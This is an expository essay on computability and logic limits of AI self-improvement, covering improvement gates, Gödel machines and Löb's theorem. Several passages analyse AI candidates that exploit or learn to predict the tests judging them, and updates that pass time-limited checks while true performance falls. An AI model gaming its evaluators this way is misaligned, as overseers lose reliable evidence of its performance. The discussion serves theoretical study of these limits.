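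John von Neumann arrived at a similar design in the late 1940s. He was puzzled that machine tools make things simpler than themselves while living things have offspring at least as complex as they are. His solution has a constructor that builds any machine from a description on a tape, a copier that duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and a controller. The controller makes the copier duplicate the tape and the constructor build what the tape describes, then attaches the copied tape to the result. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself. If someone adds another device to the description, the offspring has that device too and passes it on.

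Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size build only simpler machines. Above that size, he wrote, the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex. By complexity he meant roughly how much a machine can do, though he never defined it exactly. His design shows that logic doesn't forbid a machine from building one more capable than itself, but it doesn't explain where the description of the better machine comes from. In biology, that description comes from copying errors and natural selection.

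In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for AI. They conjecture that a system can keep rewriting itself without help only if it contains a usable description of everything it might change and can simulate itself from that description. They prove that an idealized program built this way can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of rewrites, and that any self-contained idealized program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must be built this way. They judge that current language models have only fragments of this ability. A model's weights, for instance, are far too large to fit in the text it can read at once.

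For ordinary programs this threshold is very low, since a program that prints its own text can fit on one line. For language models the threshold may not matter much, because the structure was proved necessary for complete control over one's own code, and a system can improve with less control than that. An AI agent that devises a better training method and runs it can produce a better successor without reading any of its own weights, much as farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without reading its genome.

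### Problems with no fastest program

So a self-rewriting program can't add to the questions that programs can decide. It can still answer them faster, and for some questions the speedup has no limit.

Manuel Blum proved this in 1967. There is a yes-or-no problem, solvable by computer, such that every program p that solves it has a rival q that also solves it, with

$$\mathrm{time}_p(n) > 2^{\,\mathrm{time}_q(n)}$$

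for all but finitely many inputs n. Where p takes a trillion steps, q takes fewer than 40. But q also has a rival that is faster by the same margin, and so on without end. The theorem remains true if any other computable function, however fast-growing, takes the place of the exponential. A machine working on Blum's problem could therefore improve forever and never reach a best version, although every version computes the same answers.

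Many everyday problems do not allow the endless speedups that Blum built into his problem. Sorting n items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and known methods already come close to that. Blum also proved in 1971 that, even when faster programs exist, no mechanical procedure can turn every program for a given problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. For a large class of problems, however, a procedure can always produce a program that is faster on infinitely many inputs.

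A self-improving program can also stop improving long before it reaches any mathematical limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of running an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Blum's theorem shows that endless improvement is possible for some problems, but that is no reason to expect it from a particular machine.

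### The information limit

Another limit concerns information. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would make a shorter program possible.

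Now consider a closed, deterministic system, which takes in nothing from outside and makes no random choices. To reproduce its state after n steps, one needs only its rules, its starting state and the number n. A short program can take these three things and run the system for n steps. Writing sₙ for the state after n steps, this gives

$$K(s_n) \le K(\text{rules}) + K(s_0) + K(n) + c,$$

where c is the length of that short program. Everything on the right is constant except K(n), which is at most about log₂ n, the number of binary digits in n, plus a little extra to mark where the number ends.

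Suppose the system runs for about 10¹² steps. Writing the step count takes 40 binary digits, and marking its end takes perhaps a dozen more. A trillion steps of self-modification therefore add about 40 bits and a small overhead, roughly the information in five typed characters, and another trillion steps add one more bit.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, derive this bound and also prove a converse. If the system never repeats a state, one can recover n from the state by running the system again and counting the steps until that state appears. The complexity of the state therefore stays within a constant of K(n), so it grows very slowly but has no upper limit.

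A Turing machine can output a machine more complex than itself, contrary to a common objection that Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed among the arguments against self-improvement. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the series must produce one more complex than itself. All of the added complexity is in the model number, though. McCabe (2008), replying in the same thread, accepted the counterexample but thought it missed the point, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't what matters for intelligence. A billion identical computers are hardly more complex than one by this measure, but together they can do far more.

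Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney later built the bound into a formal model. In this model, a goal assigns a score to every output. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising the longer it runs and never falls, and a new version is an improvement, roughly, if it reaches higher scores in the same time. A self-improving program outputs an improved version of itself, which outputs a further improved version, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the n-th version grows no faster than log n, because anyone with the first version and the number n can reconstruct it. He also wrote a program that is self-improving under his definitions, though he called it rather trivial.

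Yampolskiy infers from the bound that self-improvement could yield only very limited knowledge in practice. Hegelich and colleagues also use a complexity bound to argue against fixed architectures. Both arguments depend on how well Kolmogorov complexity measures what a machine gains when it improves.

### Why the limit does not cap skill

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how far a program can go by rewriting itself, because it ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. The shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, may be enormously long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is small. A program containing only the proof checker and the statement of the hypothesis could find it by trying all strings in order of length and stopping at the first one that Lean accepts as a proof. This would take far longer than the age of the universe, so having the program is much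 less useful than having the proof.

A more practical example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself and became far stronger than any human. (It made random choices while learning, but a short program that generates random-looking numbers could supply those.) Written in binary, 44 million has 26 digits, so AlphaZero's complexity need not have grown by much more than 26 bits between the first game and the last. A commenter in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* says that AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games differ by a few characters of source code, but only the second can play well right now.

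In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this difference, called logical depth. An object's logical depth is the time that its shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to output it. A million zeros are shallow because their shortest program finishes quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program just contains the results and prints them. The weights of a trained chess program are probably deep, because they have a short description but apparently can't be computed from it quickly. Bennett proved that a fast process has only a very small probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. Creating depth therefore takes computing time, which a closed system can supply by continuing to run.

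Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study what a learner with limited computing power can gain from such a process. They define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure, as opposed to apparent randomness, that such a learner can extract from data. One experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on the current states of itself and its two neighbours, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what random rows of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

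The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly because its pattern is simple. They made no progress on rule 30 because they couldn't distinguish its output from random data. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they trained for longer, and this rule produced by far the most epiplexity. All three rules are equally long and take a computer the same number of steps to run, so neither program length nor running time determines how much there is to learn. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

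This matters for systems that generate their own training data. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses the same measure to argue that such data help only when they are neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. A self-improving system can therefore stall for lack of suitable problems. The task itself may also limit improvement. Computer scientists solved checkers in 2007, and a more intelligent program cannot improve on perfect play.

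Hernández-Orozco and colleagues look for a stricter standard of open-ended evolution than rising Kolmogorov complexity, which a program can achieve by listing all strings in order. They use measures that count random strings as simple, such as Bennett's logical depth, and require complexity to keep rising without large drops. They prove that any system meeting this standard must be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can identify all the steps at which the system has adapted to its environment. This limits how well anyone can predict the system, but the system can still adapt without such an algorithm.

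### What comes in from outside

The information limit also holds only for a closed system. If the system receives inputs, their complexity must be added to the right-hand side of the bound, where it can easily exceed all the other terms combined. A three-megabyte photograph can contribute about 24 million bits, compared with about 40 bits from a trillion steps of closed computation.

An AI can learn some facts only by observation. As the commenter in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out, an AI that hasn't seen how a coin landed can't find out by building a more intelligent successor. But an AI can draw many more conclusions from what it already knows, and read a great deal of existing data, before it needs new observations.

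In his exchange with Denis, Mahoney said that true self-improvement uses only the information available at the start, so he did not count machine learning, human education or evolution. His bound is correct for the process he defined, but it has little bearing on companies that train models on the internet and test them in the world, or on an AI that takes over that work. McCabe made the same point more bluntly, noting that the input to any real device is so complex that the issue is moot.

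### Wiedermann's ceiling

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued in 2012 that even systems in contact with the world have an upper limit, and Yampolskiy includes this limit in his review. Wiedermann models a thinking system as a series of finite machines, each taking over from the last. No algorithm has to generate the series, because evolution or outside events may determine the next machine. In theory, such a series can therefore answer questions that no program can, but only if uncomputable information gets into it, and nobody knows how to obtain such information on purpose.

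Wiedermann then places human-level intelligence at or below a class of problems called Σ₂. Each is the problem of deciding whether there is a number x such that every number y passes a test that a program can carry out. "There are only finitely many twin primes" has this form, since it means that beyond some number x there are no more pairs of primes that differ by 2. The class includes the halting problem and harder problems. Computers can't solve such problems in general, however fast they become, so he concludes that a superintelligence could not solve anything that people couldn't also solve in principle.

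Wiedermann presents the placement in Σ₂ as a thesis, which he argues for but does not prove. Even if it is right, it limits only what machines can solve given unlimited time, not how fast they can solve it. He expects future machines to solve the same problems as people, but much faster and more reliably. A machine that did a century of human research in a week would be a superintelligence by Good's definition without exceeding Wiedermann's limit.

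### Machines beyond Turing's

Some researchers have tried to get past the limit on what programs can compute by changing what counts as a machine. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann, partly with Eduardo Sontag, studied neural networks whose weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits. If the weights are fractions, these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute. With arbitrary real weights they can do more, because a single weight can contain an infinite table of answers. For example, its n-th digit might be 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so the network would only need to read the right digit.

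To put the table into the weight, someone would have to set the weight to an uncomputable number with unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a computation of T steps uses only a number of digits proportional to T, so short runs don't need infinite precision, but an ordinary computer with the same digits could do the same work. Physical noise would also destroy all but the first digits of the table. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, or 60 binary digits, and AI companies often store weights with 16 or fewer.

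*Towards Autopoietic Computing* (Briscoe and Dini, 2010) discusses systems that continually produce their own parts, as cells do. It reports an argument that no Turing machine can simulate such systems, because they create an unpredictable number of new states. But many ordinary programs also create an unpredictable number of states. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, and because of the halting problem, no general method can predict how much of it a program will use. Briscoe and Dini acknowledge that the claim is hard to prove from the theory of such systems alone, and they mention a computable model that Ben Goertzel designed as an alternative.

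Mark Burgin's "super-recursive algorithms" are more practical, because some of them run on existing computers. Burgin's inductive Turing machine can keep running after it displays an answer. It may revise that answer, and its result is the one it eventually stops revising. To decide whether a program halts, it displays "runs forever" while it simulates the program, and switches to "halts" if the simulation stops. The final answer is always correct, but nobody can tell when an answer is final, as with the machine that accepts every Π₁ sentence until it finds a counterexample.

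This doesn't contradict Turing, who required a program to stop and deliver its answer. A self-improving AI can use such methods without new hardware or new mathematics, but it has to act on answers it may later take back.

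## Whether a program can recognise its own improvements

A self-improving program needs a procedure for accepting or rejecting its proposed changes, here called a gate. The gate can be a set of automatic tests or a second AI that reviews the program's code. Computability theory rules out a perfect gate. Whether that is a problem for self-improvement depends on how good the gate has to be.

### Rice's theorem

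Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property of programs. A semantic property depends only on what a program does, so doubling every number is a semantic property but being less than a page long isn't. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

Suppose a program could check whether any given program doubles numbers. To find out whether a program A halts, one could write a program B that takes a number, runs A, and then outputs twice the number. B doubles every number if A halts and outputs nothing if A runs forever, so checking B would show whether A halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. A similar argument works for every other non-trivial semantic property.

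"Performs better than the current version" is normally such a property, so no program can decide it for every candidate. Programmers already work under similar limits. Many compilers reject any program that might try to add a number to a word, including some that would have run without error.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, work out what this means for machines that improve themselves. They treat an agent as a program, including any weights that come with it. A score J(p) measures how well agent p really performs, and it may be uncomputable. A gate V takes the current agent p and a candidate q, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them:

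$$\text{sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad \text{complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1.$$

Their first theorem is that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that computes V(p,q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. (By Kleene's recursion theorem, q can use its own text in this way.)
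3. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

The argument applies to any score that depends only on behaviour, such as success on a benchmark or average reward, as long as some program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues see q as the extreme case of an AI that exploits the test used to judge it.

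A sound gate has to reject q and so misses an improvement, but a second gate could accept q after running it for long enough. Once the first gate rejects q, q halts and outputs 1, which shows that it is better than p. The second gate misjudges some other candidate, much as a system that proves the Gödel sentence of a weaker one has a Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem shows that every gate misjudges some candidate, but it doesn't provide a single candidate that they all misjudge.

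### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

A self-improving system only needs to find one better candidate, not judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that receives the current agent p and the code of a generator that lists candidates. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one, and it must never return a listed candidate that isn't an improvement.

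Their second theorem is that no searcher can do this for every generator. The proof uses a generator that lists a program q first and then only copies of p. When q runs, it runs the searcher on this generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it.

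Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the right verdict on every pair with probability at least 2/3. It can use only finitely many sequences of tosses on a given pair, so an ordinary program could try them all and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct a bad candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time, because an AI that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts can learn to predict the gate. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person, since a person isn't a program that always halts. But if some program could simulate the reviewer, the theorem would apply to the reviewer too.

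They describe their proof techniques as classical and say the first theorem alone is nearly a restatement of Rice's theorem. They present the exact model of a gated improvement loop as new, along with the theorem about searching and the results below on time limits and repeated updates. Their proof also constructs a specific bad candidate, which they count as an advance. This is less novel than it sounds, because the short proof of Rice's theorem in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) uses the same kind of self-contradicting program.

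### Testing with a time limit

The impossibility disappears if the gate only has to judge what a program does within a time limit. Let the bounded score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps. A searcher can then examine a fixed number of candidates, run each for T steps, and return the first that beats the current agent. Moser and colleagues' third theorem is that this searcher always halts, never returns a candidate that isn't better by the bounded score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the candidates it examines. (It also needs a time limit on generating each candidate.)

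The trick with q fails here because the searcher takes more than T steps, so a candidate that runs the searcher inside itself can't finish in time and its bounded score is 0. The limits can change from round to round, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance. A self-improving system can therefore test each version for longer than the last.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, so the true score can fall sharply while the bounded score rises. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The first version of an agent solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth, so its bounded score is 1 and its true score is 9. Each later version speeds up one more task and fails one more, until the sixth solves five tasks quickly and none slowly. The gate has accepted every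 update, although the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

The loss in this example arises without any attempt to fool the gate. Occasionally repeating the tests with a time limit long enough for the slow solutions to finish would expose it. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### A definition of general intelligence that includes a budget

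In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes more broadly that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an AI certifying its own general intelligence or that of its successor. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and other resources. Because AGI so defined depends only on behaviour, Majumdar infers from Rice's theorem that no program can certify it.

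The budget undermines this inference. The proof of Rice's theorem needs programs that may run for any length of time, like program B, which has to wait for A. Such a program would exceed the budget, so it wouldn't be a candidate for AGI. If there are finitely many tasks and a computer can simulate and score them, a certifier can run the agent on every one. If there are infinitely many, the certifier can use random samples to estimate the agent's success rate as closely as anyone likes, but it can't settle a case where that rate is exactly the pass mark.

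Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from counting as AGI, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate that the definition permits. If the definition permits 5% failures and an agent fails on 1% of tasks, changing less than 4% of the mix cannot raise its failure rate above 5%. Majumdar is right that a claim of general intelligence should specify the tasks, but a self-improving system only needs evidence that the next version is better at its work, not proof that it is generally intelligent.

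### Gates that miss some gains

A gate can be sound or complete, but not both. One that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof that it is better. Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

These misses matter little with the simple score. If the current agent halts with the wrong answer, running it and its improved successor is enough to prove the improvement. The gate misses an improvement only when the current agent runs forever and the gate's axioms can't prove that it does. With a more demanding score, such as one that requires the right answer to every input, the gate can also miss a perfect successor because its axioms can't prove that the successor is perfect.

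In practice, gates mostly rely on statistics. *SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine", which requires statistical evidence, rather than a proof, that a candidate beats the current version. As *TAME* (2026) explains, this gate divides an error budget among the rounds, so that the probability of accepting even one harmful change in the whole run stays below a chosen level. Some other gates accept a candidate even if it is slightly worse, and these losses can add up. If each of a hundred accepted updates lost half a percentage point, the total loss would be 50 points.

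An error budget can cover an endless series of edits if each edit gets a smaller share than the last. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses this method and makes the gate abstain when the evidence is unclear. It does not claim that the complete system is safe, because the agent proposing the edits might learn to exploit any slack in the tests.

Stronger guarantees are possible for a restricted class of programs. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) sets a fixed limit on the capacity of the models an agent may turn itself into, which is roughly the variety of patterns they can fit. A single large enough set of test data then gives reliable results for all of these models at once. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least a fixed margin, however many edits there are. But an error rate can't fall below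 zero, so with a margin of one percentage point there can be at most 100 such edits. A rule for accepting edits that has this guarantee therefore can't support open-ended improvement unless somebody changes the margin or the measure of error.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that kept changes to itself only when the evidence for them was clear. The agent, based on a language model with 27 billion weights, spent several nights writing edits to itself and testing them on copies. It kept an edit on only one night, when five tests clearly favoured the edit and none went against it. On the other nights it found the same failure and wrote edits to correct it, but it withdrew them all because no test clearly favoured any of them. Some of those edits might have helped slightly, and a rule that requires clear evidence will miss such small gains.

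### When a learner can do without its teacher

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when an agent learning from a teacher can safely stop asking questions. Passing many tests isn't enough, as a small example shows. The teacher's secret rule for whole numbers depends only on their last three binary digits. The rule selects some of these positions and gives 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

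Suppose the secret rule selects the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selects only the first digit gives the same answers. But the two rules give different answers for 1 (001), so the learner still needs the teacher.

The learner gained nothing by asking about 6. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 position by position, without carrying, gives the binary digits of 6, so the learner could have worked out the answer for 6 by adding the answers for 3 and 5 in the same way. If it asks about 1 instead, only one rule fits the three answers, and the learner will be right about every whole number from then on.

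Lu's theorem covers all rules of this form, with any number of features in place of the three digits:

$$f_\theta(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x) \pmod 2.$$

Here each φᵢ(x) is a feature of x, equal to 0 or 1, and each θᵢ is 1 if the rule selects that feature. The learner can safely stop asking the teacher exactly when the features of every possible input are sums, in the sense above, of the features of inputs it has already asked about. If r well-chosen questions are enough, no deterministic method can always succeed with fewer, because fewer than r yes-or-no answers can't distinguish 2^r rules. The agent may keep rewriting the program that chooses its questions, as long as it can't alter a small check that blocks wasted questions.

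So an agent that modifies itself can know that it has mastered infinitely many cases, but only if it knows in advance which features matter and which questions would cover them. Lu proves that no program can extract this information from arbitrary code. Take any program A and define a single feature of n that equals 1 if A halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. Each value is easy to compute. If A never halts, the feature is always 0 and the learner has nothing to ask. If A halts, the learner needs to ask one question. A method that always told these cases apart would solve the halting problem. The information can still be easy to obtain for particular features, as it was for the three digits.

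Lu also ran simulations with 8, 12 or 16 features, in which most inputs came from a limited range and a small share came from the full range. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the learner dropped its teacher. Each row covers 600 tasks.

| Share of inputs from the full range | Drops teacher after tests indicate at most 2% error | Drops teacher once random questions cover every case | Asks a supplied list of questions that covers every case |
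|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 76% | 100% |
| 1% | 90.7% | 4.8% | 100% |

When unusual inputs were rare, random questions seldom covered every case within the permitted number of questions. The statistical rule usually let the learner stop, and the learner's error never exceeded 2% when it stopped, but it could still be wrong about rare inputs. The rule also needed 953 answers on average in the last row, compared with 12 for the supplied list. A simpler rule, which dropped the teacher once the learner's predictions stopped changing, did much worse. With 10% of inputs from the full range, it left the learner with more than 2% error in about a third of the tasks.

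In another experiment, the agent revised its own program for choosing questions. At first it accepted edits that scored better on its sample of inputs but didn't change the share of all inputs it could answer with certainty. After the common inputs changed, the self-revising agent could answer 50% of all inputs with certainty, averaged over the course of learning, compared with 9% for a program that stayed the same. A standard method without self-revision reached 53% with less computation.

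### Whether another logic would help

These theorems don't depend on classical logic, which makes the case for new mathematics weaker than it would be if they did. The proof about q considers two cases: the gate accepts or it rejects. It doesn't need the classical law that every statement is either true or false, because the gate always halts, so running it shows which case holds.

Forster (2021), in *Parametric Church's Thesis*, gives computer-checked proofs of Rice's theorem that don't use this law. They start from axioms about computation and are valid whether or not one accepts classical logic. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, also avoids the law. He describes the earlier proofs as classical, but Forster's are not. More interestingly, Brossard's proof doesn't need a program that refers to itself.

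Brossard's proof starts from a theorem, completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970, that no program can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For each equation, Brossard defines two programs that search for a solution. If they find one, the first starts behaving like a program that has the property in question, and the second like one that lacks it. If there is no solution, both search forever and behave identically. A checker that was always right about the property would give the two programs different verdicts exactly when the equation had a solution, so it could be used to do what the theorem rules out. A gate can therefore fail on ordinary search programs too, and banning self-referential candidates wouldn't make a perfect gate possible.

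Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, whatever logic they use. A gate with a third truth value could label difficult candidates "undetermined", but so could a classical one. Either way, the system must then install each candidate or leave it out.

A hypothetical machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs might also judge those programs perfectly. But *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* points out that Turing's argument holds for every definition of computability. The machine therefore couldn't solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind or perfectly judge successors as powerful as itself.

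*Quantum Computation via Paraconsistent Computation* redefines Turing machines with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, and uses the resulting machines to model quantum computers. But ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though very slowly, so quantum computers can't solve the halting problem either.

*Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* argues that systems that interact with the world are more powerful than Turing machines, and that only a paraconsistent logic can model them, because the world may make either a statement or its negation true. A gate that consults the world can do better than the theorems allow because it receives outside information, as does a gate that consults a person. A classical description can handle that information by recording what came in and when.

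## Whether a system can trust the successor it designs

Under a gate that accepts only changes proven to help, which seems the safest kind, the current system still has to decide whether to trust its successor's proofs, because the successor will make changes of its own. A theorem closely related to Gödel's makes that trust hard to justify, even when the successor reasons from the same axioms.

### The Gödel machine

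*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside the solver and looks for a proof that some rewrite would be beneficial.

The programmer supplies axioms that describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what the programmer knows about the environment, which events bring rewards, what resources each computation uses, and the text of the initial program. Kleene's recursion theorem shows why a program can contain a description of itself without circularity. Another axiom defines the utility that the machine should maximize, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime.

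The searcher tests programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the ones it initially considers more probable. In round i, a program with probability p gets 2ⁱ × p steps, so a program with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps in round 10 and 256 in round 11. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something they read from the machine's memory, so they can't slip in an invalid step. The searcher's aim is to prove a "target theorem" about some new program:

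$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep running the old one}).$$

Once it has a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. To keep running the old program is to keep searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that the machine could not expect to do better by waiting, provided that its axioms are consistent. (Strictly speaking, the axioms also have to be true, because a consistent system can prove falsehoods.)

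Schmidhuber admits that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. A realistic machine also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. But most improvements in AI since 2003 came from people who tried an idea and measured the result, without any proof that it would work.

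### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Let T be a system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for the arithmetical sentence "T proves P". One might expect T to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only means that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that T can do this only when it already proves P itself:

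$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P,$$

where ⊢ means "proves". For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Then T also proves that if P is false, T does not prove P.
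2. Let T′ be T with "P is false" as an extra axiom. T′ proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. T′ can carry out this reasoning too, so T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent.
5. So "P is false" contradicts the axioms of T, which means that T proves P.

### Two agents and a dam

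Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", agents whose design repeats from one generation to the next. Suppose that agent A controls the gates of a dam and must never flood the town below. It opens a gate only if it has proved from ZFC that doing so is safe. A has designed a faster agent, B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms, and must decide whether to put B in charge.

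A can prove from B's code that B will open a gate only after finding a ZFC proof that this is safe. To conclude that the town will stay dry, A must also prove that if ZFC proves an action safe, the action is safe. A needs this implication for every action B might take, because it doesn't know which ones B will choose. By Löb's theorem, ZFC can prove the implication only for actions that it proves safe. If ZFC could prove it for every action, ZFC would also prove that opening all the gates during a storm is safe. So A cannot approve B, or even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

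Checking all of B's future actions in advance would defeat the purpose of building B, because an agent that could predict a successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this limit on prediction the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. "Vingean reflection" is reliable reasoning about a future version of oneself that may be far more intelligent. It has to use general facts about the successor, much as a spectator can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. Any solution should meet this requirement, which does not itself provide a way to reason reliably about the successor.

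Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. The machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is reliable, or that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so it might keep its current program, later "prove" that it should switch to the best possible program, and then switch. Because the machine can't rule this out, it generally can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current program.

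Some rewrites avoid this problem. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where a machine earns the most by pressing a lever over and over. If the old program is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing, the machine can prove that it should start pressing now, because any delay loses reward whatever the old program does later. This proof works only because the machine doesn't need to trust any later reasoning.

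### The danger of too much trust

A programmer could give the agent an extra axiom stating that whatever its future self proves is true, but this makes the system inconsistent if the future self uses the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave the decision to the next day. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button.

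In the procrastination paradox, an agent that trusts its future self to press a button can put off pressing it forever. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this because it can't trust its future self, so it presses the button at once. A solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent hand over its work without also letting it put the work off forever.

### Successors with weaker axioms

An agent could trust only successors that assume less than it does. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each further system add a reflection principle for the previous one, as in the sequences that Feferman studied. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the successor uses only ZFC and can't approve another, and starting with a higher system only delays this.

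In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems that avoids the countdown. Each system proves only truths and trusts the next one's proofs of Π₁ sentences, which state that every number passes some test. In an environment that a program can simulate, "the AI never destroys the world" is such a sentence, because a program can check any given moment. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of long-run reward can also take this form if later rewards count for less and less. "The button will get pressed one day" is not a Π₁ sentence, so this limited trust doesn't justify endless delay.

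However, each system in the sequence trusts only the next one, so the agent can never approve an exact copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, points out that such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "parametric polymorphism" lets the successor keep the same axioms, which include a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, the agent assumes that if κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. For any particular value of κ, this is a finite countdown like the one from T₇. But the agent never learns the value, so it never reaches a version that can't trust a successor. However, it must express its goals in terms of κ, for example as staying safe for the next κ steps.

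It also trusts its copies only about future decisions. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees that a copy of itself has already worked out what to do in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy only takes actions the copy has proved safe, but it still can't use the copy's answer and has to repeat the work.

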